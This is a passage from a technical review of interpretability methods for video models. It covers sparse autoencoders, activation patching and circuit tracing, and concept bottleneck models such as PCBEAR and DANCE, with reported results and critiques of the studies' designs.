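Video models seem to spread motion over their units in this way. Li and colleagues applied their white-ball test to the individual units in the last layer of several models. In a VideoMAE trained further on Something-Something labels, 707 of the 768 units (92%) varied with the ball's motion, compared with 426 of 768 in TimeSformer and 294 of 1,024 in V-JEPA 2. Most of VideoMAE's 707 units probably mix a little motion with other things rather than specifically detecting motion, because the test is very sensitive. On artificial activations, it detected directions in which motion made up less than 0.01% of the squared length.

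### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

The design that both of the main video studies use is the TopK sparse autoencoder. It processes one token x at a time:

h = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

z = TopK(h)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E turns the token into a much longer list of numbers, one per feature, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix D then rebuilds the token from the remaining features. Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction, and b and c are learned constants.

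Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, turned tokens of 768 numbers into 6,144 features and kept 64, so about 1% of the features are active for any token. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.03 · L_aux

where L_aux is an extra term that revives features that have stopped activating. An older design has no TopK step and instead adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the features' activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

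This loss rewards accurate reconstruction from a few features and has no term for what those features mean. Researchers hope that the model's real features are the best way to achieve such a reconstruction. They then name a feature by looking at the clips in which it is most active.

### Features that flicker

Dokme and Vishwanath describe their work as the first systematic study of sparse autoencoders on video. They used two frozen encoders, DINOv2 for images and VideoMAE for video, with clips from Something-Something v2 and Kinetics-400. One feature they found was active on flat surfaces, whatever the action. Another was active for "Pushing something off the table", mainly on the pushing hand.

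The second feature is unusual. For each of the top 50 features in the DINOv2 autoencoder, Dokme and Vishwanath took the eight clips with the highest activation and counted how many shared the most common action label among them. This count can range from 1 to 8, but it averaged 1.36 and never exceeded 3. Most of these features therefore don't correspond to an action class, although they may well correspond to objects, surfaces or parts of movements.

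The sparse features were also unsteady from frame to frame. Dokme and Vishwanath measured lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a feature's values in one frame and the next, and found 0.277 for the sparse features, compared with 0.435 for DINOv2's own activations. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, vanish in frame 4 and return in frame 6, although the hand is visible throughout.

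They attribute this to the TopK step. Suppose the hand feature has a value of 0.51 and the 65th largest value is 0.50, so the hand feature is kept. If the two values swap places in the next frame, the hand feature drops from 0.51 to zero, even though almost nothing has changed. Softer ways of selecting features didn't solve the problem. The best of them kept only about 20 features per token and reconstructed the activations worse than using their average would have.

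Smoothing the features over time after training didn't help either. It reduced the accuracy of a linear probe for the action from 19.1% to about 7 or 8%. (The paper's text credits smoothing with better coherence, but in its table the best smoothed version has an autocorrelation of 0.280, against 0.277 without smoothing, and the others are lower.)

### Steadier features at the cost of reconstruction

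Dokme and Vishwanath's own solution is to add a contrastive loss during training. Let z be the features at one patch, z⁺ the features at the same patch in the next frame, and zⱼ the features at any patch in the training batch, including z⁺. The loss, averaged over patches, is

L_temp = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ)/τ) ]

where s is cosine similarity and τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar patches. Keeping the same features active from one frame to the next lowers the loss. The sum in the denominator stops the autoencoder from doing this by giving every patch the same features.

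They combined this with a "Matryoshka" arrangement, in which the first fifth of the dictionary must also reconstruct the token on its own. The table gives results for DINOv2 on Something-Something. R² is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs.

| Version | R² | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's own activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4 |
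| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1 |
| With contrastive loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2 |
| Contrastive loss and Matryoshka | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4 |
| The same, tuned for coherence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0 |

The contrastive loss alone recovered little of the lost coherence and reduced R² considerably. The Matryoshka versions did much better, but part of their steadiness may come from selecting the largest feature values across a whole batch instead of exactly 64 per token.

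Rewarding features for staying steady at a fixed patch creates a more basic problem for explaining actions. When a hand moves across the picture, even in front of a still camera, the features at each patch should change as it arrives and leaves. The loss penalises this change, so it may favour static evidence over the movement that distinguishes one action from another. Dokme and Vishwanath acknowledge the problem for moving cameras, which they consider the likely reason for weaker results on Kinetics. Probe accuracy on that dataset was 33.3% with DINOv2's own activations, 28.3% with the standard features and 30.5% with the contrastive ones.

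### Removing the ten most heavily weighted features

To test whether the probe depends on particular features, Dokme and Vishwanath followed a procedure from *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They trained the probe, set the features with the largest weights to zero, and measured its accuracy again without retraining. With the contrastive autoencoder, zeroing the top ten features lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, from 20.2% to 10.9%, while zeroing ten random features did not lower it. With the standard autoencoder, zeroing the top ten lowered accuracy by only one point.

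Those ten features hold less information than the 9.3-point drop suggests. Zeroing the top 100, which include the same ten, lowered the score by only 4.1 points. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute this to interactions between positive and negative weights. Removing a few large weights can unbalance the probe, and removing more can partly restore the balance. They also chose, for each type of autoencoder, the trained version that was most sensitive to this test. Random features are also an easy comparison, since a linear probe naturally depends more on features with large weights. The result does show that the probe relies on a few identifiable features, but not whether those features have clear meanings.

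### A score for "single meaning"

Researchers often answer that question with the MonoSemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues introduced for images. The idea is that a feature with one meaning should be active on similar clips. If aᵢ is the feature's activation on clip i and eᵢ is the encoder's vector for that clip, the score is a weighted average over pairs of clips:

MS = Σ aᵢaⱼ s(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ

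By this measure, VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's between 0.32 and 0.37. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the video encoder has much cleaner features than the image encoder, because the similarities come from the encoder under study. If an encoder gives all clips nearly parallel vectors, every feature scores high, even one that is active on a random mixture of clips.

Dokme and Vishwanath therefore recalculated the score with vectors from a third model, CLIP. Both encoders' features then scored about 0.68, so the original gap had come largely from how each encoder arranges its vectors. The new score doesn't establish that each feature has a single meaning either. It would have to be well above the score for randomly chosen clips to do that, and all twelve autoencoders scored between 0.668 and 0.683 despite their different training.

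Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found further reasons to distrust such scores in image models. They had a language model name a feature from written descriptions of image patches and the feature's activations on them, then use the name to predict its activations on other images, half of which were random. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and dataset, this score showed no strong relationship with the MonoSemanticity score or with reconstruction quality. All the autoencoders had a reconstruction R² of about 0.9 or more, but their average prediction scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

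The prediction score also has weaknesses. A feature can score badly because the descriptions left something out. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the score with human judgments for only two features, "branches" and "water". Over 14 images, the model's scores and the people's had a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Still, prediction on new examples is a more demanding test of a name than finding a common theme in the examples that suggested it.

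### Looking for the moment an object changes

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) applied the method to V-JEPA 2, using 5,000 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos. In half of the clips, an object changed, for example in shape or texture, and annotators had marked the frame where the change began.

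V-JEPA 2 turned each eight-second clip into 8,192 tokens of 1,024 numbers each. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 32 active per token, and reconstructed 71% of the variation in the activations. Tjitrahardja then trained linear probes to tell whether an object changed. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random clip with a change higher than a random clip without one, was 0.751 for the sparse features and 0.702 for V-JEPA 2's own activations.

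This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of sparsity because the sparse probe received 524,288 numbers per clip, 16 times as many as the other probe, and the two were trained differently. The result also comes from a single split of the data, with validation clips from only 60 videos.

Tjitrahardja looked for features worth naming by comparing each feature's average activation near the marked frame with its average in the rest of the clip. For each of the ten features with the largest increase, he examined five clips in which the feature peaked close to the change. He gave five of the features tentative descriptions, such as a hand approaching an object before contact or a hand applying force, but the other five remained ambiguous. The clearest feature was 3610, which was active when a hand changed its grip on an object or repositioned it.

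Even the clearest of these names has weak support. All the clips showed an object change, and all the peaks were close to that change. First-person video nearly always shows a hand near an object at such moments, so five clips chosen at random around the change might suggest similar names. A better test would include clips of hands moving objects without changing them, and moments when feature 3610 is active but no hand is visible.

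The timing results are also weak. If a feature detected changes, its peak should come later in clips where the change comes later. The strongest correlation Tjitrahardja found between the two times had an absolute value of 0.15. He takes this as a sign that the features respond to what is visible rather than to a fixed point in the clip. However, a feature that always peaked in the middle of the clip would also show no correlation. It could even show higher activation near the change, because the changes came on average close to the middle. Tjitrahardja recommends shuffling the marked times between clips as a control, which would help here. He also calls for tests that alter the features, and concludes that the study has not yet established that any feature detects only object changes.

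### What a random dictionary can achieve

Higher probe accuracy is weak evidence that a dictionary contains meaningful features. Dokme and Vishwanath trained a control autoencoder whose decoder kept its random starting values, so its features had arbitrary directions. Training the decoder as well improved reconstruction from an R² of 0.578 to 0.910 when they averaged the activations over each clip, which suggests that it learned something about the data, but probe accuracy only rose from 19.6% to 19.7%.

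Having more inputs may explain much of the benefit in other tests too. When Dokme and Vishwanath used written action labels to search for matching clips, the first result was correct 4.6% of the time with DINOv2's own 768 activations, 5.4% with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which also has 768 numbers, and 13.0% with the 6,144 sparse features.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. During training, they kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 in an automated naming test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when the researchers edited features to change the model's answers. This limit still allows real learning, since over a third of a direction's squared length can lie outside its starting direction. Even so, high scores on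 these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

To check this directly, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common. TopK's better result is encouraging for the two video studies, but an autoencoder trained on everyday clips could still miss a rare movement that decides a particular label.

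Some concepts may not match any single feature in the dictionary. The autoencoder gives each feature one direction, but the experiments on V-JEPA 2 found that information about the direction of motion was spread over dozens of directions. A dictionary might split that information into many features, none with a clear name. Processing each token separately could make this worse, so *EraseSAE* (2026), which removes unwanted concepts from models that generate video, uses an autoencoder with filters over space and time.

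### From frozen encoders to working classifiers

An explanation based on an autoencoder's features also omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Dokme and Vishwanath's standard autoencoder left out 55% of the variation in DINOv2's activations, and Tjitrahardja's left out 29% in V-JEPA 2's. These percentages don't measure importance, so the missing part could be irrelevant to a label or could decide it. One can test this by replacing the activations with their reconstruction and seeing how the model's output changes, but the result can be hard to interpret. Joseph and colleagues found with their Prisma toolkit that the replacement sometimes improves a model's performance.

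Both video studies also trained new probes on frozen encoders. A feature that helps such a probe may have no effect on the classifier that someone actually uses. In October 2026, Li and colleagues instead studied three models that already classified Something-Something clips. They trained sparse autoencoders of the older type on these models, partly because TopK features flicker. They used the white-ball test to identify the features that respond to motion, removed those features' directions from every token, and let the model's own classifier label the clips.

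The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,740 clips. For comparison, Li and colleagues removed the same number of features, chosen either at random or because they showed the least sign of responding to motion.

| Model | Features removed | None removed | Motion features | Least motion-related | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 109 | 62.9 | 57.2 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 62 | 68.1 | 57.8 | 54.0 | 56.2 |
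| TimeSformer | 16 | 49.5 | 46.0 | 45.5 | 49.0 |

VideoMAE was the only model in which removing motion features did the most damage of the three removals. In V-JEPA 2 it did the least, although the labels in this dataset depend heavily on movement. The results were no clearer on 35 pairs of actions that differ in a single aspect of motion, such as pushing something to the left or to the right. When V-JEPA 2 had to choose between the two labels of a pair, removing motion features lowered its score by 1.7 points, and removing random features lowered it by 2.2.

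Setting single features to an extreme value had more visible effects. One VideoMAE feature that varied with horizontal motion switched the label between "spinning continues" and "spinning quickly stops" in two thirds of the clips. But the value was far above the feature's normal range, and in V-JEPA 2 some of the least motion-related features could also switch labels. These results show that a single feature can influence the classifier, but not that it normally does.

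The mixed results have several possible explanations. Most of the dictionary never activated for the white ball, so the test could not detect features for other movements, such as a hand moving left. Other directions may have carried the same information as the ones removed. Li and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the classifier works out the movement itself by combining static position features from several frames. In that case, correctly naming every feature in the encoder would still not show how the model turns positions into an action. Finding that step requires tracing information between parts of the model, for example with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another.

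## Can the computation behind a prediction be traced step by step?

A model can carry information about a ball's direction through every layer without using it to predict the label. Tracing a prediction therefore means finding both where the information is present and which parts of the model compute with it. A circuit is a small set of parts and connections that together produce a behaviour. Researchers look for circuits mainly with linear probes, direct logit attribution, ablation and activation patching.

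### Reading information out of a layer

A linear probe turns an activation vector r into a single probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · r + b))

Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for clips with some property and close to 0 for clips without it. The model doesn't change. If the probe also works on new clips, the layer contains information about the property, or about something that usually accompanies it.

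In video, a probe can succeed by using only an accompanying cue. *V-JEPA-LM* reports that probes read an object's direction of motion with 98.8% accuracy from V-JEPA and 97.4% from SigLIP, although SigLIP processes each frame separately. For both encoders, the object's position at the first time step was enough to give the answer. V-JEPA did much better than SigLIP at telling whether a clip ran forwards or backwards (80.8% against 65.3%).

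Direct logit attribution starts from the output instead. In ViViT, every layer adds to the class token, so its final value is its starting vector c₀ plus 24 additions uᵢ, one from the attention step and one from the MLP of each layer. If we treat the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling, the logit for "bowling" splits in the same way:

logit = w · c₀ + Σᵢ w · uᵢ + constant

where w contains the classifier's weights for "bowling". This gives each addition's direct contribution but misses indirect ones. If attention in layer 4 fetches information about the pins and the MLP in layer 10 turns it into evidence for "bowling", layer 10 gets all the credit.

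### Removing activations and copying them

Ablation removes a part of the model to test whether the model needs it, but the test can mislead when other parts carry the same information. Activation patching replaces a part's activations with those from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates patching with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". After running both prompts, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough to cause the shift in this context.

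The usual score is the share of the difference that the patch recovers:

R = (m_patched − m_target) / (m_source − m_target)

Here m is a measure of the model's output, the source is the run that supplies the activation, and the target is the run that receives it. Suppose the source clip shows a drawer opening, the target clip shows it closing, and m is the logit for "opening drawer" minus the logit for "closing drawer". If m is 4 for the source, −2 for the target, and 1 for the target after patching, then R = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. The patch recovers half of the difference and changes the label, because m is now positive. If m were −0.5 after patching, R would be 0.25 and the label would still be "closing drawer".

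*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that R can fall below 0 if a patch pushes the output the wrong way, or exceed 1 if it pushes the output too far. It also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control, because a copied activation may be incompatible with its new surroundings.

### Inside the bowling model

Chereddy applied all four methods to the two bowling clips that ViViT gave the same label, to find out whether the model represents the difference between a strike and a gutter ball.

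A probe on the class token told the two clips apart with 100% accuracy from layer 0, the first of the twelve. Chereddy attributes this to superficial differences between the clips. A perfect score was close to guaranteed anyway, because two videos yield few substantially different points, and a linear classifier with 768 inputs can separate up to 769 points in almost any arrangement, however they are labelled.

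Direct logit attribution showed the evidence for "bowling" building up from layer 9 onwards. In the strike clip, one attention head in layer 10 attended to the ball's path and then the pins. In the other clip, it attended to the gutter and then the untouched pins. Chereddy describes the head as an outcome detector, but attention weights show only where a head takes information from.

Next, Chereddy set to zero the 313 tokens (10% of the total) with the highest scores for "bowling". In the strike clip, the "bowling" logit fell only from 17.00 to 16.66. "Bowling" was still about 1,850 times as probable as "throwing ball", down from 2,900 times. In the gutter clip, the logit fell from 16.52 to 16.50. Chereddy concludes that the model represents the outcome separately from the label, but measured only the logits, which don't show what happened to the representation of the outcome. Chereddy also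 didn't test the effect of zeroing 313 random tokens. The ranking of the tokens is doubtful too, because the classifier takes only the class token as input, so the other tokens can affect the logit only indirectly.

The main evidence comes from subtracting the gutter clip's activations from the strike clip's. The length of this difference, Δ, grew from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at layer 11, the last layer. Chereddy then copied the output of one attention or MLP block at a time from the strike run into the gutter run, and measured how far the layer 11 activations moved:

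Recovery = (‖Δ_patch‖ / ‖Δ‖) · sign(Δ_patch · Δ) · 100%

where Δ_patch is the change that the patch caused.

| Layer | Attention block (%) | MLP block (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4 | 60.2 |
| 5 | 50.2 | 57.5 |
| 6 | 43.6 | 49.1 |
| 7 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| 8 | 37.7 | 42.1 |
| 9 | 44.4 | 58.7 |
| 10 | 47.6 | 43.4 |

Chereddy infers from these results that attention gathers the evidence and the MLPs combine it into a concept of success.

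### How much the patching results support

The recovery formula compares lengths and accounts only roughly for direction. Suppose the full difference is (10, 0) and a patch moves the activations by (1, 6). The patch covers a tenth of the distance towards the strike and mostly moves the activations sideways. The movement has length 6.1, so the formula gives 61%, higher than any score in the table. All fourteen scores are positive, which suggests that the patches push towards the strike to some extent, but the scores don't measure how far.

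The scores also aren't shares of a whole, since they add up to 672%. A patch in layer 4 changes what every later layer computes, so its score includes the effects of those changes. MLPs score five points higher than attention on average, but lower in layer 10. Even a consistent lead could mean only that MLP blocks add longer vectors. What an MLP adds also depends on the information attention has already gathered.

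The difference may also grow for a simpler reason. Each layer adds to the activations it receives, so they may get longer with depth for any clip. If the activations of both clips became 3.3 times as long while the angle between them stayed the same, the difference would grow from 75 to 250 even if the model computed nothing about the outcome. Comparing two clips of strikes, or dividing the difference by the length of the activations, would test this.

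The two videos also differ in ways other than how the throw ends, and Chereddy acknowledges that the circuit might depend on details of this pair, such as background textures. Because the model labels both clips "bowling", no patch between them could show that the outcome matters for the label. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests for this kind of effect in models that answer questions about images, by measuring the share of examples in which a patch changes the model's top answer. The bowling study establishes that the two clips produce different activations and that changes in the middle layers affect the last layer, but not that the difference represents success.

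### A stronger design, from images

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) give an example of more convincing evidence in *Seeing Through Circuits*. They treat an image transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks and whose edges carry one node's output to another. For each class, they took 128 images that the model classified correctly and made a copy of each with the object removed and the gap filled in. They then went through the edges, replacing the value each edge carried with the corresponding value from the copy. If the logits hardly changed, they left the edge out of the circuit.

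For a standard image classifier, fewer than 10% of the edges were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the chosen class. A circuit that pushed every image towards the class would also pass this test, so the researchers also used circuits to change what a model does. Writing a word on a picture can make CLIP classify the picture as that word, and these attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time when the text was large. Suppressing the circuit behind them reduced their success rate to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

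Even so, repeating the search with other images of the same class gave a somewhat different circuit. Of the edges found in either circuit, 60 to 80% were in both. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy in the model, so a published circuit may be one of several that would suffice.

The copies they chose keep the background the same, so edges that carry only background information have the same value in both runs and drop out of the circuit. The researchers see this as an advantage because they want circuits for objects. But the resulting circuit would not show whether a model recognised bowling by the lane.

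A bowling study of this kind would need many pairs of videos showing the same throw, one with the pins falling and one with them standing, and a model whose label depends on the outcome. The Something-Something dataset would suit this kind of study well because it has separate labels for doing something and pretending to do it, and a patch could switch the model's prediction from one to the other.

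### Partial circuits in video encoders

In their physics study, Joseph and colleagues used pairs of videos that are identical until one frame, when, for example, an object vanishes or changes shape in one of them. Probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 distinguished possible from impossible videos with about 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Around a third of the way through the model, accuracy jumped to roughly 85–95%. The direction of motion became readable at the same depth, where some attention heads mainly connect nearby tokens.

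To test whether those local connections matter, the researchers suppressed them and ran the probes again. In the table, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction of direction. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is the control.

| Local attention suppressed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| In space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
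| In time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| In both, over a smaller neighbourhood | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

The small change on ImageNet is good evidence that suppression doesn't simply break the encoder. Joseph and colleagues conclude that both video tasks depend on the same mechanism. But the setting that nearly erased direction harmed physical judgments less than suppressing temporal attention alone did, so the two tasks may rely on partly different connections. Action classification on Something-Something showed no jump at this depth, so it is unclear how much an action model uses the mechanism.

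Yang and colleagues directly tested the distinction between success and failure, using 500 clips of completed actions, such as opening or tearing something, and 500 of failed or pretended ones. Disabling the quarter of heads that mattered most for recognising actions lowered accuracy on this task by 19.3 points in V-JEPA and 16.1 in V-JEPA 2. These encoders therefore seem to use many of the same heads for actions and outcomes, which makes a separate outcome circuit less likely. However, the researchers trained a new probe after each change, and ViViT may work differently.

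They also found that switching off a block's MLP considerably changed which heads in that block mattered most, so the contributions of attention and MLPs are hard to separate. The clearest mechanism came from the quarter of V-JEPA's heads that attend over the shortest distances in the picture. Disabling these heads lowered action accuracy by 43.6 points. Giving each one a fixed attention pattern, the same for every clip, recovered 56% of the loss. Much of what these heads do is therefore like a convolution, which combines neighbouring patches in the same way whatever the video shows. Yang and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues both acknowledge that they haven't identified a complete circuit.

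### Routes through video-language models

Researchers have traced longer routes in video-language models, mainly with attention knockout, which sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity so that one group of tokens receives nothing from another. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) blocked attention between frames in the first half of a model's layers. On questions the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell by 18 to 61 points, depending on the task. In one example, the model's answer about a purple sphere changed from "to the right" to "to the left".

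The researchers concluded that information passes between frames in the early and middle layers, then to the words of the question, and finally to the position that produces the answer. When they kept only these routes, which make up 42% of the attention connections, accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the full model and 40.1% with the same number of random connections. They had chosen the routes using tasks from the same benchmark, so the results on a second benchmark are a fairer test. On that benchmark, accuracy was 29.2% with the chosen routes, 30.2% for the full model and 23.1% with random connections.

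Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, studied how such models track the order of frames. Reversing the frames lowered the probability of the correct answer by 15.5 points on multiple-choice questions, but reversing only the position codes lowered it by less than two points. Their explanation is that each token receives information only from earlier tokens, which builds the order into the computation. ViViT's attention runs in both directions, so this can't explain how it tracks order, and findings about one kind of model may not carry over to the other.

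The choice of output measure can also change which computation researchers trace. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, asked Qwen2.5-VL to choose between two descriptions of a video. On questions about the order of events, it was right 77% of the time when it answered "A" or "B". When the researchers instead compared the probabilities it assigned to the two full sentences, it was right 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Their knockout experiments needed the sentence probabilities, so for these questions they trace a computation that favours the wrong description more often than not. The researchers suspect that the model's preferences for particular time expressions are partly responsible.

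*SyncRA* (2026) comes closer to the matched design that the bowling study lacked. Its questions are about what is on screen when a certain cue is spoken. It pairs each clip with a copy in which two stretches of video are swapped, so both contain the same footage and sound. In the 215 cases that the basic version of the model answered correctly, copying in the other clip's video activations from the stretch with the cue moved the answer 91% of the way to that clip's answer. Copying them from the other stretch moved it 12%. This shows which moment the answer depends on, but not which heads or MLPs compute it.

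### Why video lags behind text

Joseph and colleagues built the Prisma toolkit to make up for the lack of tools. It gives access to the activations of more than 75 vision and video transformers, including ViViT and V-JEPA. Users can save activations, switch off parts of a model and search for circuits automatically. Prisma's trained sparse autoencoders are for the image encoders CLIP and DINO, so anyone studying sparse features in video still has to train their own.

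Matched pairs of videos are hard to make, even with better tools. In a sentence, one can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and leave every other word alone. But changing a strike into a gutter ball in a video means altering the ball, the pins and perhaps the bowler's reaction over many frames, and any editing error adds another difference that the model can detect.

The number of tokens also means that fine-grained patching takes many runs. Patching both blocks of all twelve layers at each of ViViT's 3,137 positions would take 75,288 runs for a single pair of clips, compared with 168 for a seven-token sentence in a language model with as many layers. Patching whole blocks takes only 24 runs but can't show which part of the clip mattered. Gradients can estimate the effects of many patches at once, but when Żukowska and colleagues tried a simple version of this method on images, the resulting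 circuits were hardly better than random ones.

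## How does a concept bottleneck for video work, and what does it cost?

A concept bottleneck model scores each clip for every concept on a fixed list, and its classifier receives only those scores. Researchers therefore don't have to find the model's concepts and then show that its predictions depend on them, as they must with a model trained without a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2020.

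Most video versions start from an encoder that someone has already trained, and leave its parameters unchanged. The encoder f turns the clip V into a vector x. One matrix turns x into concept scores z, and a second turns the scores into logits ℓ:

x = f(V)

z = W_C x

ℓ = W_A z + b

Training has two stages. Researchers first train W_C to predict which concepts occur in each training clip. They then freeze W_C and train W_A on the action labels with the loss

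L = cross-entropy + λ [ (1 − α) · ½ Σ w² + α Σ |w| ]

where the sums run over all the weights in W_A. The second sum pushes most weights to exactly zero, and with the usual setting of α = 0.99 it dominates the penalty. Each class then depends on only a few concepts.

A concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight for that class. Because the classifier is linear, these contributions plus the constant b equal the logit. The logit from ViViT's last layer can be split the same way, but into contributions from 768 numbers without names.

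### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a model has three concepts and must decide between "baseball swing" and "golf swing". The numbers are illustrative.

| Concept | Score | Weight: baseball | Contribution: baseball | Weight: golf | Contribution: golf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso twists, both arms swing | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Baseball bat | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseball field | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
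| Logit | | | 4.4 | | 1.1 |

The logits differ by 3.3, which makes "baseball swing" about 27 times as probable as "golf swing". To switch off the field, we set its score to zero and recompute the logits. They become 2.6 and 2.0, so the label stays the same, but "baseball swing" is now only 1.8 times as probable. If we switch off the bat as well, the logits are 1.6 and 2.0, and the label changes to "golf swing". Testing the field in an ordinary model would require editing the video, which has side effects.

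A concept can support the predicted class but support the runner-up even more. The swing makes the second-largest contribution to "baseball swing", 1.6, but it contributes 2.0 to "golf swing", so it counts slightly against baseball in this comparison. The field accounts for 2.7 of the 3.3 difference between the two scores, because it supports baseball and counts against golf. The video studies usually list contributions to the predicted class only, which explains what supported the label but not why it scored higher than the runner-up.

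Some models rescale concept scores to an average of zero. In those models, switching off a concept by setting its score to zero treats it as present to an average degree rather than absent.

### Finding words for movement

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts and training clips labeled with them, and producing these by hand is expensive. *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification* (2022) describes a system that extracts the concepts from written descriptions of the videos and trains the whole model at once, with one loss for the concepts and one for the activity. A later approach, also from image research, needs no descriptions. A language model proposes words for each class, and an encoder trained on images or videos paired with text scores how well each word fits a clip.

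This works well for "baseball bat" or "tennis court", but less well for movements. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that knowledge of movements is tacit, meaning that people recognise a movement easily but have trouble putting it into words. "Arm swing" could describe boxing, tennis or brisk walking, and a description precise enough to separate them would be long and hard to picture. The Perception Encoder's 2.2% accuracy on Something-Something class names suggests that the encoders also handle such phrases poorly.

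Prototype-based models explain a prediction with examples instead of named concepts. They store typical parts of training examples and score a class by how closely the new input resembles them. Gulshad, Long and van Noord tried this for video in 2023. The viewer still has to work out whether the resemblance lies in the movement, the posture or the setting.

### Poses as concepts: PCBEAR

*PCBEAR* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) uses human poses instead of words as concepts. A pose estimator marks 17 points on the body in each frame, which reduces a person to a moving stick figure without clothes or background. *PCBEAR* then cuts these pose sequences into short overlapping stretches and clusters them into groups of similar movements. Each group is a concept, illustrated by its most central member. A clip has the concept if at least one of its stretches falls into the group.

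The pose estimator only supplies labels for training. W_C learns to predict them from the encoder's output, so the finished model takes ordinary video.

The stretches can also be one frame long, in which case the concepts describe single postures. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the number of concepts in brackets. All results use VideoMAE as the encoder. KTH-5 is the KTH dataset without "jogging", which overlaps with walking and running. Penn Action has 15 sports and exercise classes, and HAA-49 has 49 classes chosen from a larger dataset of fine-grained human actions.

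| Concepts | KTH-5 | Penn Action | HAA-49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 95.3 | 79.6 |
| Words | 96.0 (30) | 97.5 (80) | 77.6 (300) |
| Single postures, short list | 95.3 (30) | 97.7 (80) | 81.1 (300) |
| Pose sequences, short list | 96.1 (30) | 97.3 (80) | 78.7 (300) |
| Single postures, long list | 96.9 (3,324) | 97.8 (170) | 82.7 (2,046) |
| Pose sequences, long list | 96.5 (257) | 97.9 (328) | 83.9 (2,145) |

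PCBEAR matches or beats the plain model on all three collections, but its best results on HAA-49 need over 2,000 concepts for 49 classes. With the short concept lists, single postures did better than pose sequences on two of the three collections. Since a single posture contains no movement, and a handstand or a yoga position is recognisable from one frame, the accuracy figures are weak evidence that the model relies on movement.

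Shortening the list of concepts lowers accuracy. On Penn Action, accuracy was 97.9% with pose sequences sorted into 328 groups, 96.7% with 63 and 93.5% with 17. With only three groups, the model couldn't separate the 15 classes.

Individual examples are more encouraging. When the researchers played a "clean and jerk" clip backwards, so that the lifter seemed to lower the barbell, the model labelled it "squat". In another clip, the model mistook a tennis forehand for a serve, but it gave the correct label when the researchers switched off the concept that contributed most, a movement unrelated to forehands.

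### DANCE: separate concepts for movement, objects and scenes

PCBEAR cannot show that a bat or a tennis court influenced the label. The same group's next model, DANCE (NeurIPS 2025), therefore has three separate sets of concepts.

For movement, DANCE again uses clusters of pose sequences, but only from key moments. Lee and colleagues find these moments by looking for large changes in pixel values, then cut a short clip around each. They discard sequences in which the pose estimator has low confidence in the joints or the joints jump implausibly between frames. W_C then learns to predict a yes-or-no label for each cluster.

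For objects and scenes, they gave GPT-4o the name of each action class and asked for the objects that commonly appear and the places where the action usually happens. They removed long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too similar to the class name. The label for each remaining phrase is the similarity between its vector and the clip's vector in an encoder trained on video with text. The concept layer learns these labels by minimising

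L = −(z³ · c³) / (‖z³‖ ‖c³‖)

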